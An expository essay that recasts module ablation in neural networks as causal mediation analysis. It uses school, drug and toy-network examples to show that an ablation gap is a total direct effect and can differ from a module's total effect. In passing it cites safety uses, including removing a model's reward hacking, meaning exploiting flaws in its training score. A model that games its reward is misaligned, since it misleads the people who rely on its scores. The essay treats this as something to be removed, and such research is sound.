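# What Ablating a Co-Trained Module Estimates, in the Terms of Causal Mediation Analysis

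## Removable modules, and the statistics of direct and indirect effects

In machine learning, an ablation is the removal of part of a model to see what changes. Researchers use ablations to find out which parts of a neural network matter for which behaviour. Sometimes developers plan the removal before training. They add a part to the network, train the network with it attached, then detach it and measure the behaviour again. When some behaviour drops, they commonly conclude that its basis was in the removed part.

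Whether that conclusion follows depends on what quantity the drop measures. Statisticians in epidemiology and the social sciences approach such questions with causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a cause has through an intermediate variable from the effect it has in all other ways. Most of its vocabulary comes from two papers, published in 1992 and 2001.

### Modules that come off

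A neural network computes with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in small steps. For each batch of examples, the training procedure computes a gradient, which gives the direction of a small change to each weight that would improve the network's performance on those examples. It then applies those changes. A *module* is a set of parameters that one can switch off without changing the rest of the network. The parameters that remain are the *kept weights*.

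Several kinds of component fit this definition. An adapter is a small set of weights added to an existing network, usually so that further training can change only the adapter. An expert is one of many parallel blocks in a mixture-of-experts network, where a small component called a router selects a few blocks for each word or word fragment. A memory table is a bank of stored vectors that the network looks up as it processes text. A block of neurons inside an ordinary layer also counts if someone has marked it off in advance and can set it to zero.

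Such modules currently have at least three uses. The first is removing hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) places what a mixture-of-experts network learns about dangerous subjects in designated experts, which a developer can then delete. The second is removing reward hacking, in which a network in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by a score) earns its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A developer can let an adapter absorb the unwanted behaviour and then discard the adapter. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies this method to unintended behaviours generally. The third is finding out what a memory module does. Researchers can switch off a module, such as the block of neurons that *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reserves for memorized text, and see what the network loses.

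*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) states the reasoning most plainly: each module trains on one type of data, so removing it "eliminates the corresponding capability while preserving the others".

Attaching a module does not by itself put any particular behaviour into it. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, steers behaviour into a module by letting chosen examples update only chosen parameters, so that those parameters store what the examples teach. The procedure, nicknamed "expand-route-ablate", adds parameters, sends the updates from the unwanted data into them, and deletes them at the end. In the hazardous-knowledge case, text on dangerous subjects updates the designated experts and general text updates the original ones, while the routers learn from both. The method's appeal is clear in the simplified network that *Memorization Sinks* analyses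 mathematically, where only one layer trains. In that network, a memorized sequence must be stored in the reserved weights because "its gradient cannot change any of the other parameters".

Larger systems seldom separate this cleanly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), for example, describes parameters that both the wanted and the unwanted data update and that stay in the model after the removal. More generally, the kept weights were trained alongside a working module and might have ended up different without it. A module's presence can therefore affect the finished model's behaviour both through what the module computes at test time and through how it changed the other weights during training. Mediation analysis was developed to separate routes like these, and it is easiest to learn from an example without neural networks.

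### A training programme, homework and an exam

Judea Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, imagines a school that offers some students an enhanced training programme. Students in the programme pass the exam more often, but they also do more homework, which helps with exams. How much of the programme's success is due to the homework?

In mediation analysis, the programme is the *exposure* (A = 1 for students in it, A = 0 for others). Homework is the *mediator*, a variable through which the programme may have part of its effect (M = 1 for more than three hours a week, M = 0 otherwise). Passing the exam is the *outcome*, Y. Suppose the school assigned students to the programme at random and found the following.

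| | Share doing the homework | Pass rate with homework | Pass rate without homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the programme | 75% | 80% | 40% |
| Outside the programme | 40% | 30% | 20% |

Statisticians define "due to" using *potential outcomes*. Every student has an outcome Y(1) that would occur with the programme and an outcome Y(0) that would occur without it, and the programme's effect on that student is the difference between them. We can observe only one of these outcomes, because a student either enters the programme or does not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomization doesn't reveal individual effects, but it makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences, so the difference between the average Y(1) in one group and the average Y(0) in the other estimates the average effect.

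When the mediator is homework, M(1) is the amount a student would do in the programme and M(0) the amount the same student would do outside it. Y(a, m) is the outcome if someone set the exposure to a and the mediator to m. Y(1, M(0)) is therefore the outcome if the student enters the programme but does only as much homework as he or she would have done outside it. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, describe this situation as an "in-between" world, between no programme and the full programme. In the other such world, the student stays outside the programme but does as much homework as he or she would have done in it, which gives the outcome Y(0, M(1)).

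From here on, let each Y stand for an average over all students. The table then gives four pass rates:

- Y(1, M(1)) = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70
- Y(1, M(0)) = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.56
- Y(0, M(1)) = 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.275
- Y(0, M(0)) = 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.24

The first and last are the pass rates of the two groups. The middle two combine one group's pass rates with the other group's homework habits, which requires an assumption discussed below.

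### Six effects, and two ways to split the total

Every effect in causal mediation analysis is a difference between two of these quantities, or between two outcomes with the mediator set to a stated value.

| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.46 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 0.50 with homework, 0.20 without |
| Pure (natural) direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.32 |
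| Total direct effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 0.425 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.035 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 0.14 |

The controlled direct effect is how much the programme would add if the school forced every student to do the homework, or forbade it. The pure direct effect instead holds each student's homework at the level it would have without the programme, M(0), and the total direct effect holds it at the level it would have with the programme, M(1). The indirect effects hold the programme fixed and change only the homework, from M(0) to M(1). The pure indirect effect is the result of this change without the programme, and the total indirect effect is the result with it.

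"Pure" means that the other route is off during the measurement, and "total" means that it is already on. The labels come from *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) called the pure direct effect "natural", because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have for each person rather than one that an experimenter imposes on everyone. "Natural" is now the more common label in applied work, but it is less clear. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure one, while *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses it for the total one. "Pure" and "total" avoid this ambiguity, but readers can confuse a total direct effect with the total effect, which is a different quantity. Nguyen and colleagues drop the older labels for that reason.

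The total effect is the sum of a direct and an indirect part, and the sum comes out right in two different ways:

- total effect = pure direct + total indirect: 0.46 = 0.32 + 0.14
- total effect = total direct + pure indirect: 0.46 = 0.425 + 0.035

In the first line one switches on the programme and then lets homework respond. In the second, homework moves first and the programme follows. The direct part grows by 0.105 from the first line to the second, and the indirect part shrinks by the same amount. This 0.105 is the *interaction term*:

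Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 0.70 − 0.56 − 0.275 + 0.24 = 0.105

One can see where it comes from in the original table. The programme raises the pass rate by 50 points among students who do the homework and by only 20 points among those who do not, so homework makes the programme worth an extra 30 points. The programme also brings an extra 35% of students to do the homework. Multiply the two, 0.30 × 0.35, and the result is 0.105. This part of the effect needs the programme and the additional homework together, and neither has a better claim to it. Whichever route one switches on second collects it. Steen and Vansteelandt write the same thing as an equation, in which a is the exposure on the direct route and a′ the exposure as the mediator receives it:

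Y(a, M(a′)) = β₀ + β₁a + β₂a′ + β₃aa′

Here β₁ is the pure direct effect (0.32), β₂ the pure indirect effect (0.035) and β₃ the interaction (0.105). One may also report the three separately, a refinement attributed to VanderWeele.

The choice of split affects what one would tell the school, because homework accounts for 30% of the programme's success on one split and under 8% on the other. Both figures are correct. Pearl reads the larger as the share for which the extra homework was necessary, because it would vanish if homework could not respond to the programme, and the smaller as the share for which the extra homework would have been sufficient by itself. Nguyen and colleagues think that people who ask how much of the effect took each route are assuming, without saying so, that the routes do not interact, so they do not regard the two answers as a defect of the method.

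Pearl describes an extreme case in which a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, because the drug causes headaches, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. The total effect of the drug is then a full recovery. The pure direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the pure indirect effect is zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The total direct effect and the total indirect effect each equal the full recovery, because all of it comes from the interaction between the drug and aspirin. Someone who computed only the total direct effect would credit the whole recovery to the drug, and someone who computed only the total indirect effect would credit it to the aspirin.

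The issue was easy to miss in older methods because they used linear equations. Mediation analysis began with the path analysis of the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and 1930s, and social scientists later carried it out with linear regression. Suppose a one-unit increase in the exposure changes the mediator by α and directly changes the outcome by β, and a one-unit increase in the mediator changes the outcome by γ. Then the direct effect is β, the indirect effect is αγ and the total effect is β + αγ. Linear equations without a product term have no interaction, so the pure and total versions of each effect are equal and there is only one way to split the total effect. This is not guaranteed in a nonlinear system such as a neural network.

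### An outcome that nobody observes

The calculation of Y(1, M(0)) above weighted the pass rates of students in the programme by the homework of students outside it. But Y(1, M(0)) is defined for each individual student, as the outcome if that student were in the programme but did exactly the homework he or she would have done outside it. To arrange this, the school would have to know M(0) for a student whose A is 1. It can learn M(0) only by keeping the student out of the programme, and then it is too late to see what the programme would have done. The quantity combines two states that exclude each other, so the literature calls it a *cross-world* outcome.

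Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which the same people go through both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Randomizing the homework as well as the programme identifies the controlled direct effects but not the pure and total ones, because assigning homework does not show what a student would have chosen.

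The weighting above is justified if we assume *cross-world independence*, meaning that the outcome a student would have under a given exposure and a given amount of homework, Y(a, m), is statistically independent of the homework the student would do under the other exposure, M(a′). In practice, analysts assume this among people who share the same measured background characteristics. The assumption fails if, for example, the students who would do homework even outside the programme are unusually well organized and therefore benefit less from doing homework inside it. The 80% pass rate, which is an average over all students, would then be wrong for them.

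The cross-world assumption matters a great deal with these numbers. Suppose we keep every figure in the table and allow randomized experiments on both the programme and the homework, but drop this one assumption. The pass rate Y(1, M(0)) could then lie anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, depending on how the students who would do homework outside the programme overlap with those whom homework helps inside it. The pure direct effect could lie anywhere from −0.04 to 0.56 and, by the same reasoning, the total direct effect anywhere from 0.20 to 0.65. The assumption narrows these two ranges to 0.32 and 0.425, and no data from the school could confirm or refute those values.

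The assumption also fails if the exposure changes a third variable that influences both mediator and outcome. For example, the programme might raise students' confidence, which separately affects their homework and their exam performance. Measuring the third variable does not fix this, except under a specific parametric model.

According to Pearl, these difficulties led researchers to neglect such effects for nine years after 1992, regarding them as empty of empirical content. The 2001 paper revived them by stating conditions under which data determine them, and their worth has been disputed since. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, ask what a health authority could do with such an effect. Women on hormone replacement therapy have more mammograms, and more mammograms find more cancers, so part of the therapy's association with breast cancer may run through screening.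 A health authority could not act on an estimate of that part, because there is no way to give untreated women the screening they would have had under treatment. Naimi and colleagues recommend controlled direct effects, which correspond to something a policy can carry out.

Pearl's defence is that some policies disable a route without fixing any variable. A manufacturer might reformulate the drug from the aspirin example so that it no longer causes headaches. Each patient would then take as much aspirin as they would without the drug, so the pure direct effect of the old drug predicts how well the new one will work.

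The disagreement is narrower than it looks. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) agree that no randomized experiment on exposure, mediator and outcome yields the pure direct effect unless one adds assumptions. They show that Pearl's account of how an experiment could measure it tacitly adds variables, and that with these variables included, the pure direct effect becomes an ordinary comparison between two treatments. Nguyen and colleagues use a related picture for teaching, in which the exposure is really two exposures that have always occurred together, one acting on the mediator and the other on everything else. If an experimenter could set them separately, there would be four ordinary conditions, Y(1, 1), Y(1, 0), Y(0, 1) and Y(0, 0), and all the effects that compare them could be measured. With students and patients,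 separating the two exposures is sometimes plausible and sometimes, as Robins and Richardson note of a variant of Pearl's case, much more controversial.

### Mediation analysis inside a trained network

Some of these obstacles disappear with a neural network. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the definitions to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that predict the next word of a text. Given the words "The nurse said that", one of these models assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he", a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The swap of words is the exposure, the ratio is the outcome, and the total effect is the proportional increase in the ratio, about 92.6.

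The mediator in this work is an activation, meaning a value that the network computes between input and output. It may be the activation of a single neuron, or the weights that an attention head (a component that determines how much each word draws on the others) assigns for that input. To get the pure direct effect, Vig and colleagues fed in the sentence about the man while forcing the neuron to keep the value it had for the nurse. To get the pure indirect effect, they fed in the sentence about the nurse and forced the neuron to the value it had for the man. No student can be in these cross-world conditions, but a network can. Researchers can run the same network on the same sentence repeatedly, record any value inside it, and write that value into another run, so they don't need a cross-world assumption.

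They found that the effects were concentrated. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. They were also surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects added up approximately to the total. Both were pure effects, so their sum leaves out the interaction term (in the exam example, the sum is 0.355 and the total is 0.46). The interaction must therefore have been small for the components they examined. This finding is about gender bias in these models and is not a reason to expect small interactions elsewhere.

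Much of interpretability research, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, has since taken this form. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organizes the field by the type of mediator that researchers choose: neurons, attention heads, whole layers, or directions in activation space that line up with no single neuron. The standard measurement compares a normal run with one in which the researcher replaces the mediator's value with its value on a different input, its average over many inputs, or zero. Researchers call the result an "indirect effect", even when the intervention knocks out the component. The name makes sense because the exposure is the input and the component lies between input and output, so it may not apply when the exposure is something else.

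The weights stay fixed throughout such an analysis, and training comes up only as a side check. Vig and colleagues ran one of their tests on a copy of the small GPT-2 with random weights and found a total effect of 0.12, compared with 112.28 for the trained model. Training therefore produced the bias, but the comparison doesn't show how.

For removable modules, the exposure is instead the presence of a module, and the mediator is the kept weights as training left them. A researcher can change the input and record an activation's alternative value in a fraction of a second, but has to retrain the network without the module to learn what values the kept weights would have taken.

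## What the drop after removal equals

Let K(1) be the kept weights' values after a network trains with a module attached, and K(0) their values after the same network trains on the same data without one. At test time, a tester can load either K(1) or K(0), and can attach the module or leave it out in both cases. Let Y(d, t) be the resulting behaviour score, where d is 1 if the module is attached during the test and 0 if it is absent, and t is 1 if the kept weights are K(1) and 0 if they are K(0).

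Having the module corresponds to being in the school programme, the kept weights to homework, and the behaviour score to the pass rate. The unit of study, a student in the school example, is now a training run, meaning a set of starting weights and a body of data in a certain order. Y is again an average, this time over runs that differ in their random details. Y(d, t) is short for Y(d, K(t)), which has the same form as the nested outcome Y(a, M(a′)).

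| | Kept weights K(1), trained with the module | Kept weights K(0), trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Module attached at test | Y(1, 1): the full network, as training left it | Y(1, 0): a trained module transplanted onto weights trained without one |
| Module absent at test | Y(0, 1): the ablated network | Y(0, 0): the network that never had the module |

In a *deployment ablation*, the developer detaches the module from the finished network and measures the behaviour again without further training. This fills in only the left column of the table. The drop, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), is the *ablation gap*.

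### The ablation gap is a total direct effect

The total direct effect was Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)), the effect of the exposure with the mediator held at the value it takes under exposure. With the kept weights as the mediator, this becomes:

total direct effect = Y(1, K(1)) − Y(0, K(1))
= Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)
= ablation gap

The derivation requires the kept weights to be the same in both terms. This holds in a deployment ablation because detaching the module doesn't change any other weight. If the developer fine-tunes the network after the removal, even briefly, the kept weights are no longer K(1) and the drop measures a different quantity.

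The total effect compares having the module throughout with never having it. To express it in terms of the table, one needs what Steen and Vansteelandt call the composition assumption, Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a): setting the mediator to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing. A network satisfies this almost trivially, since loading K(1) and attaching the module reproduces the network that came out of training. Gao, Li and Luo (2020), in *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect*, then split the total effect by subtracting and adding a single term. Here the term is Y(0, 1):

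total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)
= [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]
= ablation gap + pure indirect effect

The pure indirect effect is the change in score, positive or negative, that comes from having trained the kept weights with the module, measured with the module absent. An ablation gives no information about this effect, because Y(0, 0) is not one of the two scores it produces. Suppose removing a module lowers a score by 30 points. The total effect is 30 points if training with the module did not change how well the kept weights perform without it, zero if it made them 30 points worse, and 50 if it made them 20 points better.

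The direct and indirect effects must be paired correctly to sum to the total effect. Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, writes both splits of the total effect τ as τ = δ(t) + η(1 − t), where δ(t) is the direct effect with the mediator at its value under t, and η(1 − t) is the indirect effect with the exposure held at 1 − t. The ablation gap is δ(1), so it must be added to η(0), the pure indirect effect. Adding the gap to the total indirect effect instead would count the interaction twice. In the school example, that mistake gives 0.425 + 0.14 = 0.565, when the true total is 0.46.

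The interaction itself is the amount by which the effect of attaching the module changes when the kept weights go from K(0) to K(1):

interaction = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]
= Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

Gao and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the interaction in a two-factor experiment, p₁₁ − p₀₁ − p₁₀ + p₀₀, where the p's are the four group averages. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same expression for the mediated part of the interaction in VanderWeele's scheme.

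The first bracket is the ablation gap and the second is the pure direct effect, so the ablation gap equals the pure direct effect plus the interaction. Removing the module eliminates any part of the behaviour that needs both the module and the kept weights that trained beside it. An ablation therefore attributes all of that part to the module, although removing the adapted kept weights would also have eliminated it.

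For a single network, the ablation gap is also a controlled direct effect. It compares the network with and without the module while holding the kept weights at their saved values. A developer can run both versions in minutes, so the comparison avoids Naimi and colleagues' objection to effects that correspond to nothing a policymaker could do. The gap correctly measures what this network loses without the module.

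### Two switches in place of one

The school could not observe Y(0, M(1)), because the programme teaches students during the same weeks in which it leads them to do more homework. Researchers studying people therefore have to assume cross-world independence or accept a range of values. In *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015) used data from an HIV programme in Nigeria to study how much of the effect of antiretroviral drugs on treatment failure runs through patients' adherence to the regimen. They derived upper and lower bounds with and without cross-world independence, and found the conclusions somewhat sensitive to that assumption.

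A module plays its first role during training, while the kept weights change, and its second later, when it is present or absent during testing. A developer can set its presence separately at each stage, so they can measure Y(0, 1) by training with the module, detaching it and running the test. This requires no assumption about unobservable worlds.

Measuring Y(0, 0) for the same unit takes one more step, which is also impossible with people. Robins and Richardson recall a remark from 1992 that one could observe a cross-world outcome if one could record the mediator under one exposure, "return each subject to their pre-intervention state", and then apply the other exposure. This usually can't be done, and they mention the case where the outcome is death. A developer who saved the starting weights can reload them, train again without the module on the same data in the same order, and obtain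 K(0) for the same run that produced K(1). This gives the effect for an individual run, whereas randomization never gives the effect for an individual student. The obstacle is the price of a second training run, which for a large model can be reason enough not to do it.

In 2010, Robins and Richardson described this kind of separation for a treatment with two components, building on Pearl's example of cigarettes. Smoking causes heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and that the other toxins in smoke affect the heart without changing blood pressure. Then the expected heart-attack rate among smokers who switch to nicotine-free cigarettes is Y(1, M(0)), the outcome of smoking with the blood pressure of a non-smoker.

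Robins and Richardson replace the variable "smoking" with two variables, N for nicotine and O for everything else in the cigarette. In the existing data, N and O are always equal because people either smoke ordinary cigarettes or don't smoke. The cross-world outcome becomes the outcome when N = 0 and O = 1, and an experimenter can randomly assign people to that combination once nicotine-free cigarettes exist. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects* (2025), which uses the same approach to separate the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia, calls such a quantity "manipulable" for this reason.

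Researchers now call effects defined this way *separable effects*. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), which credits the concept to Robins and Richardson, applies it to a question outside medicine. For a removable module, presence in training corresponds to nicotine, and presence at test corresponds to the other toxins. The ablated network is like a person who wears a nicotine patch and does not smoke, and the transplanted network is like a smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes.

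*Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) notes that there are two separable direct effects, because the other component can be held at either setting. The ablation gap is the effect with the training switch held at 1. *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) reports that the pure indirect effect and the interaction also carry over when one defines them by setting the two components separately.

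Splitting a treatment into components is sometimes far-fetched. In Robins and Richardson's harder case, nicotine is the only harmful chemical. It acts on identical receptors in the heart and in the neck, where it raises blood pressure. The body also makes its own nicotine. To switch off only the route through blood pressure, they have to imagine a microscopic cage around the cells in the neck and a chemical tag on the cigarette's nicotine, so that the cage blocks the tagged nicotine but lets the body's own through. Removable modules avoid this problem because training is over before the test begins.

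### What the two switches must not do

Two components that can be set separately may still each affect the outcome by more than one route. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, state the two conditions under which separable effects equal the effects of ordinary mediation analysis. For every individual, the component that acts on the mediator must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and the component that acts on the outcome must not affect the mediator.

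They also argue that a reasonable measure of an indirect effect should be zero whenever no individual has a working path from exposure through mediator to outcome. They show that if the two conditions hold only on average across a population, the separable indirect effect can fail this test, which would lead researchers to find mediation where there was none. They conclude that the idea is easier to test but its interpretation is less secure.

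For a module, the second condition holds as long as nothing trains during the test, because attaching or detaching the module cannot change weights that are already fixed. The first condition holds in the bottom row of the table because, in every run, a module absent at test can affect the score through its presence in training only by way of the kept weights. The pure indirect effect therefore passes Chen and Lin's test. If the module never changed the kept weights, or changed them only in ways that do not affect the score, then Y(0, 1) = Y(0, 0). The reverse inference is weaker, because the pure indirect effect can also be zero when gains in some runs cancel losses in others.

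The top row is more complicated because training with the module attached also determines the module's own weights. This gives the training switch a second path to the score that does not pass through the kept weights. The cell Y(1, 0) has no trained module to attach, because no module took part in training.

The usual remedy is to borrow the module from the co-trained run. If W is its weights at the end of that run, one can define "module attached" as "W attached" in both columns, and Y(1, 0) becomes the score of K(0) with W attached. The first condition then holds in the top row too, because the module's weights no longer vary with t. But Y(1, 0) is now the score of a combination of parts that no training procedure would produce. In a deep network, the two parts may also fit badly even if both runs learn the same features, because the runs can store those features in different neurons,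 so the borrowed module reads from the wrong ones.

One could instead freeze K(0) and train a new module on top of it. That is a sensible experiment, but it measures something else, as the example below shows. The ablation gap, the total effect and the pure indirect effect do not use Y(1, 0). Only the interaction, the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect depend on how one fills that cell, so experiments that transplant modules need a careful description of where the module came from.

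### Two weights that share a slope

The smallest network in which these quantities differ has two weights. Its output is (k + m)x, where x is the input, k is the kept weight and m is the module. The correct answer is always x, so the total slope, k + m, has to reach 1. Detaching the module sets m to zero, and the behaviour score is the remaining slope, k.

Suppose training minimizes the squared error ½(1 − k − m)², with inputs scaled so that their average square is 1. Raising k or m by the same amount changes the output equally, so the gradient is the same for both. Under *gradient flow*, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move according to

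dk/ds = a(1 − k − m)
dm/ds = b(1 − k − m)

where s is training time and a and b are the learning rates of the two weights. If both start at zero, m is always b/a times as large as k. The weights stop moving when k + m = 1, which gives

k = a/(a + b) and m = b/(a + b)

With equal learning rates, each weight ends at 0.5. Without the module, the equation is dk/ds = a(1 − k), and k goes to 1 by itself. So K(1) = 0.5, K(0) = 1, and the borrowed module W is 0.5. The table adds two cases in which only the ratio of the learning rates differs.

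| | Equal rates | Module 10 times faster | Module 10 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, Y(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablated, Y(0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Never had it, Y(0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transplanted, Y(1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Ablation gap | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | −0.5 | −0.91 | −0.09 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal rates, removing the module halves the slope, because half of the finished network's slope is in the module. But a network that never had the module reaches the full slope of 1, so the total effect is zero. While the module was attached, it supplied part of the slope, so the error shrank sooner and the kept weight stopped growing at 0.5. The kept weight's shortfall from 1 is the pure indirect effect of −0.5, which exactly cancels the ablation gap.

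With a learning rate ten times higher on m, the ablation gap rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the data and the full network's function are unchanged. Every pair of weights with k + m = 1 fits the data perfectly, so the split between k and m depends on the optimizer's settings. Ablation can therefore attribute any share between 0 and 1 to the module, depending on b/a.

Other arbitrary choices also change the ablation gap. If the kept part of the network has nine parallel weights instead of one, all ten weights receive the same gradient, each ends at 0.1, and the ablation gap is 0.1. If the developer trains k alone until it reaches 1 and then attaches the module, no error is left for the module to learn from, so the module and the ablation gap both stay at zero.

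This last case also shows why training a new module on K(0) can't replace transplanting one. The new module would end at 0, giving a combined slope of 1, while the transplanted network has a slope of 1.5. Using 1 instead of 1.5 for Y(1, 0) would change the pure direct effect from 0.5 to 0 and the interaction from 0 to 0.5.

An equally large ablation gap can come with a very different total effect. Suppose the correct answer is x + z, where z is a second input uncorrelated with x, and the output is kx + mz, so that only the module has access to z. The behaviour of interest, the slope on z, is 1 in the full network and 0 in both the ablated network and the network that never had the module. The ablation gap and the total effect are therefore both 1. In the earlier example, raising the module's learning rate can bring the ablation gap arbitrarily close to 1 while the total effect remains zero,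 so ablation alone does not distinguish the two situations.

The example shows that a large gap does not imply a large total effect, even when training works perfectly and there is no interaction. Real networks are larger and nonlinear, so the example cannot show how often a large gap occurs with a small total effect.

### An interaction that depends on the scale

The interaction is zero in the additive example because the two weights contribute independently to the output. Suppose the module multiplies instead, so that the output is k(1 + m)x and detaching it again sets m to zero. With equal learning rates and both weights starting at zero, gradient flow keeps (1 + m)² − k² equal to 1 throughout. Training ends when k(1 + m) = 1, and the two conditions together give k ≈ 0.786 and m ≈ 0.272. The slopes are:

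- full: 1
- ablated: 0.786
- never had the module: 1
- transplanted: 1.272

The ablation gap is 0.214, the total effect is again 0, and the pure indirect effect is −0.214. The interaction is now 1 − 0.786 − 1.272 + 1 = −0.058. The module adds 0.272 to the network's slope when the kept weight is 1, but only 0.214 when the kept weight is 0.786, because it multiplies a smaller weight.

Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale used to compare scores. Steen and Vansteelandt note that a total effect can also be split on a ratio scale, as the product of a direct and an indirect ratio. In the multiplying network, attaching the module multiplies the slope by 1.272 whichever kept weight is in place, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. In the additive network, attaching the module doubles a slope of 0.5 but raises a slope of 1 by only half, so there is an interaction on the ratio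 scale. There is none on the difference scale, because both slopes rise by 0.5. Behaviour scores in machine learning may be accuracies, log-probabilities or rates of some unwanted act, and a finding that an interaction is present or absent holds only for the scale used.

### When the kept weights cannot move

In one common arrangement the ablation gap does equal the total effect. Developers who train an adapter often freeze the rest of the network. If every kept weight stays at its starting value whether or not the module is attached, then K(1) = K(0), and the two columns of the four-cell table are identical. It follows that Y(0, 1) = Y(0, 0), so the pure indirect effect is zero by construction. The interaction is zero for the same reason, and

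ablation gap = pure direct effect = total effect

The two-weight network is an example of this. With k frozen at 0, the module has to supply the whole slope, so the full network reaches a slope of 1 and the ablated network has a slope of 0. The network that never had the module also has a slope of 0, because nothing in it was free to learn and it stays as it started. The ablation gap and the total effect are therefore both 1.

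This holds only if every kept weight is frozen. Suppose k learns at a hundredth of the module's rate. If training stops soon after the full network has learned the task, at a slope of 0.99, the ablation gap is 0.98. A network trained without the module for the same time reaches a slope of only 0.04, so the total effect is 0.95 and the ablation gap is close to it. If both networks train a hundred times longer, k reaches 0.99 in the network without the module. It hardly changes in the co-trained network, because the module has already removed the error. The total effect falls to 0.01, while the ablation gap changes by less than 0.01.

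## Which model the ablated one is compared with

The total effect compares a network trained with the module to one trained on the same data without it. A developer who deletes a module to remove dangerous knowledge usually needs to compare the ablated network with one that never trained on the data containing that knowledge. Suppose the training data include virology papers, and the module is there to absorb the knowledge in them. A network trained on the same papers without the module is the wrong comparison because it would store that knowledge in its ordinary weights.

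The ablated network can be compared with a network trained without the module or with one trained without the data, and those two networks can score very differently. Suppose the full network scores 80% on a virology test and the ablated one scores 47%. A network trained on the same papers without the module might also score 80%, and one trained without the papers might score 45%. The module's total effect is then zero, even though ablating it lowers the score by 33 points. The effect of the papers is 35 points, and on this test the ablated network performs almost the same as the one trained without them.

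A *filtered reference model* is trained without the data that teach the behaviour. Developers who claim that deleting a module removed knowledge need to compare the ablated model with this one.

### Data that reach two sets of weights

The target data are the examples that teach the behaviour. Let x = 1 if training includes them and x = 0 if it doesn't, with the module attached during training in both cases. M(x) and K(x) are the module's weights and the kept weights at the end of training. The number after K now refers to the data, whereas in the four-cell table it referred to the module. S(m, k) is the behaviour score of a network with module weights m and kept weights k.

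The exposure is now the data, and it has two mediators. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) studies effects of this kind, which one variable has on another only along certain causal paths. Training data can influence a finished network only through its weights, so there is no direct path, and the total effect of the data is S(M(1), K(1)) − S(M(0), K(0)).

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* splits a total effect into ten components when neither mediator influences the other. Seven of them require the exposure to act directly on the outcome, so they vanish here. Three remain:

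- through the module: S(M(1), K(0)) − S(M(0), K(0))
- through the kept weights: S(M(0), K(1)) − S(M(0), K(0))
- through both together: S(M(1), K(1)) − S(M(1), K(0)) − S(M(0), K(1)) + S(M(0), K(0))

One can also measure the path through the module with the kept weights held at K(1), by computing S(M(1), K(1)) − S(M(0), K(1)). This difference includes the joint component, just as a total direct effect includes the interaction.

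In real training the mediators do influence each other, as the two weights in the earlier example did. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) allows an earlier mediator to affect a later one. With two mediators, this gives four paths (through either mediator alone, through both, and through neither) and 24 ways to split the total effect among them. The paper sets aside cases where the order of the mediators is in doubt, and in co-training the mediators have no order.

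The three formulas above avoid the problem by using both sets of weights as they are at the end of training. M(1) therefore includes any effect the kept weights had on the module during training. As a result, the effect through the module shows where the influence of the data ended up, but not how it got there. This is enough to support a claim about what deleting the module removes.

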